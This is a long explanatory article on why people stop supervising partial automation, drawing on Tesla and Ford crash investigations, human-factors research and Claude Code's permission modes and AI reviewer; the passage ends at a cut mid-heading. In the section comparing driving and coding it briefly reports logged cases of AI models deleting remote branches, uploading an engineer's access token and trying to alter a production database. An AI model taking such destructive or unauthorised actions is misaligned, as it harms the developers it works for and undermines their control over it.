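# How users turn partial automation into unsupervised automation: evidence from driver assistance and coding assistants

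## What partial automation asks of the person using it

In partial automation, a machine carries out a task continuously while a person watches it and steps in when it goes wrong. Two kinds of product have made this common: driver-assistance systems, which steer a car and control its speed, and AI coding assistants, which read a software project, change its files and run commands on the developer's computer. Both came to market on the understanding that someone would supervise them, which means following what the system does closely enough to notice an error and correct it in time. Many users stop supervising while the system is still running.

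On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was doing about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, under BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system. For most of the last five seconds before the crash, its driver was looking at the center screen, probably at directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds. The car covered roughly 165 meters in those five seconds, then hit a Honda stopped in the lane, killing its driver. These figures come from the car's recorder. According to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's driver-monitoring camera had rated the Ford driver attentive throughout.

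A hypothetical developer spends an ordinary morning fixing bugs with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. She has set it to show her each command and wait for her approval before running it. By ten o'clock she has approved forty harmless commands, and from then on she presses Yes without reading.

Neither product had changed. BlueCruise had the same software and blind spots as when its driver was last watching the road properly, and the coding assistant still stopped at every command. But each maker had designed its product to work with a person supervising it, and that person had stopped supervising.

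### Who watches the road

The vocabulary for automation in cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The taxonomy sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the moment-to-moment driving, which doesn't include choosing the destination.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching for hazards | Taking over at the system's limits |
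|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, in set conditions | System | User, on request |
| 4 | System, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Emergency braking does not lift a car above Level 0, because it acts only for a moment.

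In cars, "partial automation" means a Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Autopilot. The driver has to watch the road, catch whatever the system misses, correct it at once, and judge whether the system should be on at all. That job looks small because he may go for miles without steering or touching a pedal. But Level 2 systems miss some things by design. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car at long range, and braking hard for an overpass is also dangerous. The car's separate emergency braking might still act, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect that from current sensors at highway speed, at night, with a stationary target. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph cutoff, so the driver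 may not know that above that speed he has to watch for stopped vehicles himself.

At Level 3 the system watches the road, so the user doesn't have to. The user must still be receptive, which means being able to notice a "request to intervene", an alert that the system is about to reach its limits, and then take over. The user must also react to an obvious mechanical failure such as a burst tire. SAE International illustrates the difference between watching and being receptive with a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having watched it. After the request, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds. Level 2 includes no such guarantee, and there was no warning in San Antonio.

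All of this holds only inside the system's operational design domain, the conditions for which the maker designed it, which can include road type, weather, time of day, speed and whether lane markings are visible. Levels 1 to 4 all have such limits. A Level 3 or 4 system has to detect them and refuse to work beyond them. At Level 2, the driver has to judge whether conditions are within the limits, though the maker may enforce some of them. For example, BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on limited-access highways that Ford has approved and mapped, and only up to 80 mph, but a work zone alone does not switch it off.

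### How cars monitor the driver

Because a Level 2 system depends on a person, most cars that have one also have sensors that monitor the driver. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no technology on the market can tell what a driver is thinking. A car can only infer engagement from behavior, and each sensor detects a different aspect of that behavior.

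A torque sensor registers turning force on the steering wheel. The 2020 Tesla Model 3 in the study relied on one, so a driver with both hands resting on the wheel could get an alert, while a driver who nudged the wheel and went on reading a message would not. Capacitive sensors register touch, so the driver doesn't have to nudge the wheel, but they can't detect where the driver is looking. A camera that tracks the head or eyes comes closer to measuring attention, though it can still be far off.

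Ford's camera system counted drivers as attentive whenever they looked through the windshield and inattentive when they looked anywhere else. The first alert came after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the clock. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five indefinitely without triggering an alert. The NTSB also found that the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight. Even a perfect gaze tracker would measure only where the eyes point, which is a proxy for attention.

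When the sensor reading is inadequate, the car reminds the driver to pay attention, usually with a message on the display and then with sounds or vibration. If the driver keeps ignoring the reminders, some cars slow to a crawl or stop, and some then lock the driver out, as the Teslas did by disabling automatic steering for the rest of the drive. Mueller and colleagues note that alerts without physical consequences may have little effect on people who deliberately misuse the system. All of these responses, including the lockout, depend on the sensor reading rather than on attention itself, so a driver who keeps the reading adequate never triggers them, even when inattentive.

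### Where a coding assistant stops for approval

Suppose the developer asks the assistant to fix a failing login test. She is in Manual mode, where she approves most consequential actions one at a time.

The assistant first searches the project and opens the relevant files without a permission prompt, because Anthropic exempts a fixed set of read-only commands. It then proposes a change to a source file and stops for permission. The user can approve this one edit, or all such edits until the session ends. Next, the assistant proposes running the project's tests with `npm test`. The prompt shows the command with a short description and offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no. When the tests pass, she gets another prompt before the assistant pushes the fix to the shared copy of the code. A real session may repeat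 these steps dozens of times.

If she picks "don't ask again" for the tests, Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in that project. A rule that is too broad can approve destructive commands. A rule for `git log *` allows commands that display the project's history, while `git *` allows every command of the version-control program git, including those that discard work. A rule for `devbox run *`, which looks like permission to start a development tool, also approves `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes everything in the current folder.

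Bypass mode removes nearly all the prompts at once, leaving only a few, such as the one before a command that would erase the home directory. The first time someone uses the mode, a dialog requires them to accept responsibility. Claude Code records the answer and does not show the dialog again. Anthropic tells users to use this mode only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, where a mistake cannot damage the host machine.

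A sandbox also isolates commands, though people easily mistake it for another approval setting. A permission mode determines whether a prompt appears before a command runs, while a sandbox limits which folders the running command can write to and which network addresses it can contact. A developer who approves every command without reading it takes a smaller risk inside a tight sandbox than outside one, but a sandboxed command can still delete the folder she is working in.

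Auto mode puts a second AI model in the user's place as reviewer. Ordinary edits inside the project skip the reviewer because, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the developer can inspect them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. Most shell commands and network requests go to the reviewer. It judges them from the user's messages and the assistant's actions, without the assistant's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the assistant receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts to the user normally return. The reviewer makes mistakes, as human reviewers do. The user no longer approves most individual actions, and Anthropic built the mode for that purpose.

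### Capability, permission and behavior

What a system can do, what its maker permits, and what the user does are separate questions. "Permits" here means what the instructions authorize, which is narrower than what the product fails to prevent. BlueCruise can hold a lane for a long time without help. Ford's manual still says, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times," but the driver in San Antonio looked elsewhere.

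People often cite a system's SAE level as if it described what happened on a given trip. The levels are a disputed scheme, but SAE International is clear that the maker assigns the level and that it expresses design intent. It indicates who is supposed to be watching, but not whether anyone is. Under the standard, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even if a test driver watches its every move.

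A system is unsupervised in practice when it is acting and nobody is checking, although its design assumes that somebody is. The term describes a period of use, so the same car can be supervised at one exit and unsupervised by the next, with no change of mode or signal on the dashboard. For developers using coding assistants, permission prompts may make the problem worse, because they leave a record of approvals that looks like supervision. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, but a developer could produce a similar rate either by reading every command and finding nearly all of them fine or by approving them without reading any.

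People reach this state in different ways. The San Antonio crash looks like a lapse. The NTSB attributed it to distraction, likely by the navigation display, resulting from overreliance on the automation, and nothing in its account suggests that the driver planned to defeat the system. Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. Investigators cited misuse as well as overreliance in that crash. The driver had been drinking, was probably on her phone, and was going about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. But the difference between a lapse and misuse depends on the driver's intentions, which a recorder does not capture. Most evidence about disengagement can show that a person's eyes were off the road, but not whether the person chose to look away.

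A user who delegates only what the maker allows is still keeping to the role. This is true of someone who reads a newspaper in a Level 3 car within its operational design domain, provided they would notice a request to intervene, and of a developer who lets auto mode review routine commands. Neither case is "unsupervised in practice", because the design no longer assumes that a person is checking at that point. But Anthropic warns against using auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations, so a developer who leaves it running unattended on a live customer database has gone beyond what the maker allows.

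The limits of the automation also change over time. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the default settings required approval for every file write and every shell command. On August 14, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* had announced a week earlier, new sessions on most paid plans began starting in auto mode, and later versions extended this to all plans. A developer who approved no commands individually in March had switched off a safeguard, while one who did the same in September may never have opened the settings. Identical usage figures from before and after August 14 can therefore reflect different choices by users.

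### Where driving and coding part ways

The most obvious limit to comparing the two domains is how much time each gives a person to respond. A driver who looks up late has a second or two, while a permission prompt ordinarily stays open until the developer answers it, so she can spend ten minutes finding out what an unfamiliar command does.

The consequences also differ. In the two BlueCruise crashes, the Ford drivers had minor injuries, while three people in other cars died. Developers can use version control to restore most of what a coding assistant breaks, but the exceptions tend to be the cases that matter. Anthropic's internal log of its models' misbehavior includes cases of a model deleting branches from a remote repository after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempting to alter the structure of a production database.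 No one can undo the token's upload, although its owner can cancel the token.

When a user needs to check the automation's work depends on whether errors can be undone. A driver has to supervise the car during the drive, because no later review can undo a collision. A developer can accept a dozen edits without reading them and still supervise the work by reading the full list of changes before merging, because she can still catch an error in time. But she has to check a command that deletes cloud storage or sends data to an outside server before it runs, because afterward is too late.

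A less obvious difference is what happens when the person does nothing. A Level 2 car keeps driving until somebody intervenes or the driver fails to respond to the monitoring system for too long. A coding assistant in Manual mode stops at the prompt until the developer responds. A driver can therefore disengage just by letting their attention drift, while a developer in Manual mode has to do something, even if it is only pressing a key without reading the prompt or saving a rule that is too broad. Researchers looking for disengagement in cars therefore need cameras on drivers' faces. With coding assistants, much of it is visible in the settings and logs, although a Yes given without reading looks the same there as a careful one.

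## Why people stop checking a system that usually works

Psychologists described the difficulty of supervising automatic controllers in process plants and aircraft decades before driver assistance or coding assistants reached the market. Those controllers ran for long stretches without intervention. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet still leave them every task the designers can't work out how to automate. In a plant that mostly runs itself, those tasks are watching the controller and taking over if it fails.

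Bainbridge thought people were unable to monitor an automated system effectively for long, because vigilance experiments going back to Mackworth's in 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators do not watch equipment closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, much as a developer can approve commands without reading them.

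The half-hour figure does not carry over directly to cars or code, because a highway has traffic and bends and a coding assistant produces a steady stream of text. But Bainbridge also concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" for a reason that applies even when the operator isn't bored. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than the operator can, so the operator can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

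Taking over is also harder for someone who has only been watching. Without practice, operators lose manual skills and their sense of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant's state, whereas someone called in suddenly has to act with very little information. Bainbridge held that failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Bainbridge also noted the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most operator training.

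### Misuse, complacency and trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the "use", "misuse", "disuse" and "abuse" of automation. "Use" is choosing to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, so that the person fails to monitor it or makes biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting it, commonly because of false alarms. "Abuse" is automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, as designers and managers sometimes do, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Misuse includes honest lapses, so it covers the distracted driver in San Antonio as well as the one in Philadelphia who had been drinking. Parasuraman and Riley also held that abuse can promote misuse, which puts some of the responsibility for an inattentive operator on the designer.

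In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On that account, complacency comes more from how people divide their attention than from laziness. For example, a developer who answers email while the assistant works is attending to the task that will not get done without her. Experiments in which people only have to watch the system could therefore understate the problem.

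How closely a person monitors a system depends partly on how much they trust it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is a behavior rather than an attitude, so a person can rely on a system they distrust because they have no time to do the job themselves. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trusting the system more than that is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trusting it less is distrust, which leads to disuse.

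Trust can match a system's average performance and still be misplaced in a particular situation. Lee and See therefore described trust by its "resolution", which is how far it changes when capability changes, and its "specificity", which is whether it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system, as well as by its calibration. A driver might be right that BlueCruise holds its lane well and still trust it just as much to handle a stopped car ahead when travelling at 70 mph.

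Trust can also sustain itself, because people monitor highly trusted automation less often and so see fewer of its faults. Their trust can keep growing while the faults continue. When a navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. However, a trusting temperament does not seem to cause these lapses in monitoring. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The people most disposed to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the evidence.

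### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is a decreasing response to a repeated stimulus. Unlike trust, which involves at least a vague belief about the system, habituation requires no such belief, so it can happen to someone whose opinion of the risk has not changed.

The best evidence comes from computer security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings and found a large drop in visual processing after the second exposure. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) followed people over a five-day workweek and found the same pattern. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings, which are the closest of these to a coding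 assistant's prompts. Users heeded the standard warnings substantially less as the weeks passed. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, adherence fell much more slowly and was still high at the end.

Changing a warning's color or layout adds no information about the danger. If the change restores attention, at least some people ignored the standard version because they had stopped noticing it, not because they had weighed the risk and dismissed it.

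Habituation explains less about driving, because the road is not a repeated warning. Drivers could become habituated to attention reminders, but a driver who looks away from the road is more like Bainbridge's operator, who monitors a display on which little happens.

### When a check is worth its cost

A user might also stop checking because it costs more than it saves. Let *p* be the chance that an action contains an error, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the user's loss if it goes through, and *c* the cost of a check. Checking pays the user when

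p × d × L > c

Suppose a developer needs 10 seconds to read a permission prompt properly, reading catches half of the bad commands, and each one that gets through takes her two hours (7,200 seconds) to repair. If a fraction *p* of commands are bad, reading a prompt saves her an average of 3,600 × *p* seconds of repair work. That exceeds the 10 seconds spent reading only when *p* is above about 0.28%, or one bad command in 360. Below that, she saves time by not reading. If fatigue halves her chance of catching a bad command, the threshold doubles to about 0.56%, so she has reason to stop reading sooner as her detection rate falls over a session.

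The error may also harm other people, such as colleagues whose work it deletes or customers whose data it exposes. If their losses bring the total to ten times hers, checking is worthwhile for the group as long as *p* is above about 0.028%. Between that threshold and hers, the developer gains by not checking, but others lose. At an error rate of 0.1%, for example, reading a prompt takes her 10 seconds and saves her 3.6 seconds on average, but it saves the whole group 36 seconds.

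Economists have studied a similar gap in how people prepare for disasters. In a model by Mackowiak, people who can process only limited information are unprepared for an event when, among other conditions, it is unlikely and requires actions unrelated to those that work in normal times. Under some conditions in the model, society would be better off if people thought more carefully about rare events.

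The inequality fits permission prompts better than driving, because each prompt is a separate decision that takes a fairly definite amount of effort, while a driver has to stay attentive continuously and the chance of an error in any one second is tiny. A driver could die, which should make them far more careful than the developer. But the driver's own possible loss is still smaller than the total loss, which includes harm to people in other cars.

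### Why a better system need not be safer

Improving a system lowers *p*, which gives users less reason to check. Suppose an assistant makes an error in 1% of its actions and its users catch 90% of the errors. The errors they miss amount to 0.1% of actions. The next version makes errors in only 0.1% of actions, but its users now check about one action in eighteen and catch 5% of the errors. The errors they miss now amount to 0.095% of actions, so a tenfold reduction in the system's errors has reduced the errors that get past users by only 5%.

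In this example, users who catch 90% of errors cut the harm tenfold, as much as the engineering does, so a new version has to be at least ten times as reliable to make up for losing their checks completely. If a version were only five times as reliable and checking fell by the same amount, the rate of uncaught errors would be 0.19%, almost twice the original rate. The total number of uncaught errors also depends on use, and it nearly doubles if people give the tenfold better version twice as much work because it is better.

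These figures are invented, and the steep fall in checking is an assumption. But such a fall could be rational. An error rate of 0.1% is between the two thresholds calculated above, and in that range the developer does better by not reading her prompts.

### Whether users know the error rate

Users mostly don't know *p*, though everything above assumes they do. The arithmetic shows how hard it would be to learn *p* from experience.

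The developer who stopped reading after approving forty harmless commands may have been using an assistant she should have kept checking. If its true error rate was 1%, each check would take 10 seconds and save her 36 on average. But because she notices only half the errors, she would have about an 82% chance of noticing none in forty careful checks. Below an error rate of 0.28%, checking takes more time than it saves her. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, she would need about 2,150 checks without noticing an error, which would take six hours, or more than fifty mornings of forty checks each. Reaching the same confidence for the threshold that counts other people's losses would take about sixty hours.

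A user can learn about a system's reliability from colleagues, published tests or bugs that surface later, but the direct evidence comes from checking. If she stops checking too early, she also stops collecting the evidence that would correct that mistake. This is the loop Lee and See describe, and it makes early luck with the system matter a great deal.

A user who knows a system's average reliability can still misjudge the risk in a particular situation. BlueCruise may go thousands of miles without trouble and still be very likely to fail when it is driving at 70 mph and a stopped car appears ahead. Drivers learn almost nothing about that situation from ordinary miles. Trust also takes time to adjust after a fault. Lee and See describe time-series models in which a fault's effect on trust is strongest immediately and then fades exponentially. One such model accounted for between 60% and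 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation. A user's estimate of a system's reliability can therefore be too high or too low for a while after a software update.

### Four explanations and how to separate them

People may stop checking because their trust is justified, they have grown used to the system, they misunderstand the product, or its design permits or rewards inattention. Any of these causes could produce the same log of changes approved without being read.

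If trust is justified, the user has estimated *p* about correctly and checks when the benefit is worth the effort. Users should then check more when the stakes are higher and after visible failures. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 76.6% of those who answered the permission questions said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. An earlier flight-simulation study also suggests that not every reduction in monitoring is complacency. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compared people's monitoring with a calculated optimum. Participants with consistently reliable automation spent their attention inefficiently at first but became more efficient over time, as people learning the system would.

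Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, about a third of whom worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven kinds of action in the survey, the developers of these high-risk systems reported approving without close review more often than the rest. This contradicts the idea that people check more when more is at stake, unless it is their own loss that matters. Patients bear most of the harm from faulty medical software, so *L* may be no larger for the developer who wrote it than for other developers. Those working on high-risk systems may also have other safeguards, such as a second reviewer.

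Habituation should increase with the number of prompts a person has seen, whatever the error rate. A third of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Growing trust would produce the same answer, though, because people both see more prompts and gain experience of the system over time. Vance and colleagues' observation that attention to warnings recovered after a break is better evidence of habituation, because a break doesn't change a user's reasons for trusting a system.

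A user who misunderstands the product may believe that it handles something it does not, or that somebody else is checking. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse (2002)* distinguishes people who do not recognize that they can choose between automatic and manual control from people who misjudge the value of each. Better information should help both groups, but there is some evidence that warning people about the risks is not enough. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving coding agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used the tools. This evidence is imperfect, because knowing that agents cause incidents is not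 the same as understanding one's own settings, and careless users may run into more incidents.

The design explanation is that people stop checking because the product makes it easy to stop. A glance of 0.2 seconds reset BlueCruise's alert timer, and drivers can learn the timing of such alerts. Claude Code's approval prompt offers "don't ask again" beside a plain yes. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that approvals defeat the purpose of a fast assistant if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". If design is the cause, the same person should check more or less often when using an equally reliable product with a different design.

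These causes can operate together, since a design with too many prompts also produces habituation. An experimenter would have to change one thing at a time:

| Change | Justified trust | Habituation | Misunderstanding | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts vary in appearance | No effect | Checking recovers | No effect | No effect |
| Error rate rises, appearance stays the same | Checking rises once errors show | Little effect | Checking rises if an error contradicts the belief | Little effect |
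| User learns the true error rate and limits | No effect | Little effect | Checking rises where the limits lie | Little effect |
| Product makes inattention harder or checking easier | Checking rises where it now pays | Little lasting effect | Little effect | Checking rises |

The most informative test would give two groups of developers assistants that look identical but have different error rates, say 1% and 0.1%, and record when each group stops reading the prompts. If their trust is justified, only the group with the better assistant should stop. If both groups stop after about the same number of prompts, the error rate has little effect on when developers stop reading.

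## What crash investigations found

Crash investigations provide detailed evidence about a small number of trips, all of which ended in a collision. Two US agencies investigate crashes involving partial automation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examines individual crashes, determines a "probable cause" and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, looks across many crashes for defects that can lead to a recall.

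### Four Tesla crashes

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck's trailer that was crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. He had used Autopilot for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The car detected hands by measuring torque on the wheel, so his hands may have rested there for longer, but he did not brake or steer away from the trailer.

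NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. That September, the NTSB reported that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design let the Tesla driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The NTSB gave the design more weight in some later cases than in this first one.

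In January 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck at about 31 mph in Culver City, California. No one was injured. The vehicle ahead had just changed lanes, and the Tesla sped up into the gap. Autopilot had been on for nearly 14 minutes, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 51 seconds of that time. This time the NTSB included Autopilot's design in the probable cause, along with the driver's inattention.

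Two months later, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into a highway barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. He had probably been playing a game on his phone. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed Autopilot's steering first and the driver's distraction second, and it named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor. The driver had told people close to him that Autopilot had steered toward the same spot before, so knowing where a system fails evidently does not guarantee that a person will be watching there.

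The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 was close to a repeat of Williston. A Model 3 hit a trailer crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died. He had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for roughly the last eight. Bainbridge's point about vigilance fading over half an hour can't explain a lapse that began almost at once. The driver may already have trusted Autopilot from earlier drives, or switched it on to do something else. The NTSB again blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, and said Autopilot's design contributed. It added that Tesla had failed to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and that NHTSA had not developed a way to verify that manufacturers built in such limits.

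### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

Four crashes can't establish a pattern. NHTSA looked for one in an investigation that grew out of Teslas hitting emergency vehicles and ended in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022, its analysts worked from onboard video, event recorders and data logs. For the other 510, from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives, with videos and logs for only some. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows:

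| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off automatic steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully in use | 81 | 7 |
| Car was running a beta version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
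| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes of the first three types and excluded the other 489. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes the excluded crashes as ones with too little data, another vehicle at fault, no Autopilot in use, or no relation to the investigation. The 75 Full Self-Driving crashes must belong to the last group, since Full Self-Driving is a separate and more capable Tesla product that also requires supervision. Without them, the review covers little besides Autopilot. The exclusions also show how often initial allegations are wrong, since seven of the 29 fatal crashes turned out to be unrelated or to have happened without Autopilot fully in use.

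The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. For 109 of them, analysts could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it would have been visible for ten seconds or more. The estimate was two to five seconds in 42 crashes and under two seconds in 8.

Five seconds' warning is usually enough for an attentive driver to stop before hitting a stationary car. At 70 mph, a car covers about 156 meters in that time, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 meters per second squared, stops in about 117 meters. With three seconds' warning, the same driver would hit the stationary car at about 40 mph, and with two seconds', at about 62 mph, so attention helps much less when the warning is shortest. These visibility times are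 reconstructions, and a driver may see a stopped car some time before realizing that it has stopped.

Most drivers seem to have reacted late or not at all. In 135 crashes for which NHTSA could establish the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. These percentages partly reflect which crashes NHTSA reviewed, because drivers who braked in time mostly did not crash. NHTSA also gives no comparable figures for Teslas driven manually. The visibility times are stronger evidence because they show that many of the crashes were avoidable.

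The most damaging finding for Tesla is that these drivers crashed, in NHTSA's words, "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". A count of ignored reminders or lockouts would have missed them. Tesla also could not blame the crashes on a few people who had defeated the system, because inattentive drivers were meeting its criteria.

The 111 crashes with accidental overrides happened differently. Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and pulling the wheel firmly enough switched off the steering but left cruise control on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering it. Of the 55 such crashes reviewed in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. The driver may believe that the car is still keeping itself in its lane, so part of the problem is a misunderstanding about who is responsible for steering.

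NHTSA also compared Autopilot with Level 2 systems from other manufacturers. In the others it tested, lane-centering paused when the driver steered briefly, then resumed. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then shut off its own, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak driver engagement system with permissive operating capabilities. The comparison supports the idea that design contributes to disengagement, but NHTSA based it on tests and manufacturers' answers and did not measure how attentive each system's drivers were.

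### The recall and whether it worked

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on December 12, 2023, covering 2,031,220 cars. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla accepted in the filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but disagreed with NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring. The remedy was an over-the-air software update.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes Tesla made to Autopilot. Tesla made the attention reminders larger on some models and placed them higher on the screen. It monitored drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on, and again as they approached traffic lights and similar controls off the highway. Drivers lost access to Autopilot for a week after the system had forced them off it three or five times, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera. To address accidental overrides, Tesla let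 drivers choose a setting in which pulling the wheel switched off cruise control as well as steering, so that the car slowed noticeably and alerted them.

On April 25, 2024, the day NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot, it opened another into the recall remedy, a software update. By then it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars: nine frontal, six from loss of traction and five after accidental overrides. One part of the remedy was a new override setting. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) says that the owner had to opt in to this part and that the driver could easily reverse it. NHTSA's testers found they could change the setting while driving. With the cabin camera covered, they could not detect any difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

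NHTSA counted 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall, compared with 216 of these three types, or about 18 a month, in roughly the last year of its review. That would be a steep fall, but the count of 20 was preliminary, Tesla updated the cars at different times, and reports can arrive long after a crash. The count also doesn't account for how far people had driven on Autopilot with the new software, so it can't show whether the remedy worked. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage weekly, with and without the remedy, and for the number of times cars had prompted drivers to put their hands on the wheel. With those figures, it could have calculated whether crashes per mile had fallen and whether drivers needed fewer reminders.

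By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or nearly 99%, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not show whether drivers now pay more attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on the remedy.

### Full Self-Driving and the missing warning

NHTSA's main investigation of Full Self-Driving concerns a different obstacle to supervision. The system relies on cameras, which work poorly in glare, fog or dust, so Tesla added software to detect when their view has deteriorated and warn the driver. Bainbridge had asked who notices when the alarm fails, and this warning software seems to have had a similar failure.

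NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. Chakraborty (2026) reports that the inquiry now covers 3.2 million cars and that an engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall.

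NHTSA was still gathering evidence when it sent Tesla a letter on July 2, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It told Tesla that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. A driver watching the road can see fog but not how much of the road the cameras can no longer detect, and the manufacturer decides how much of that to tell the driver. NHTSA has not shown that the nine drivers were attentive, so poor warnings and inattention may both have contributed to these crashes.

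Two other federal inquiries into Tesla were running at the same time as this one. One concerns 58 incidents in which cars on Full Self-Driving reportedly broke traffic laws, such as by running red lights or crossing into oncoming lanes. Transport Topics reported that the incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. Electrek reported in June 2026 that this inquiry was still open and covered about 2.88 million cars. The other concerns whether Tesla reports crashes properly, which affects how reliable the crash counts are.

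### What a camera missed in two Fords

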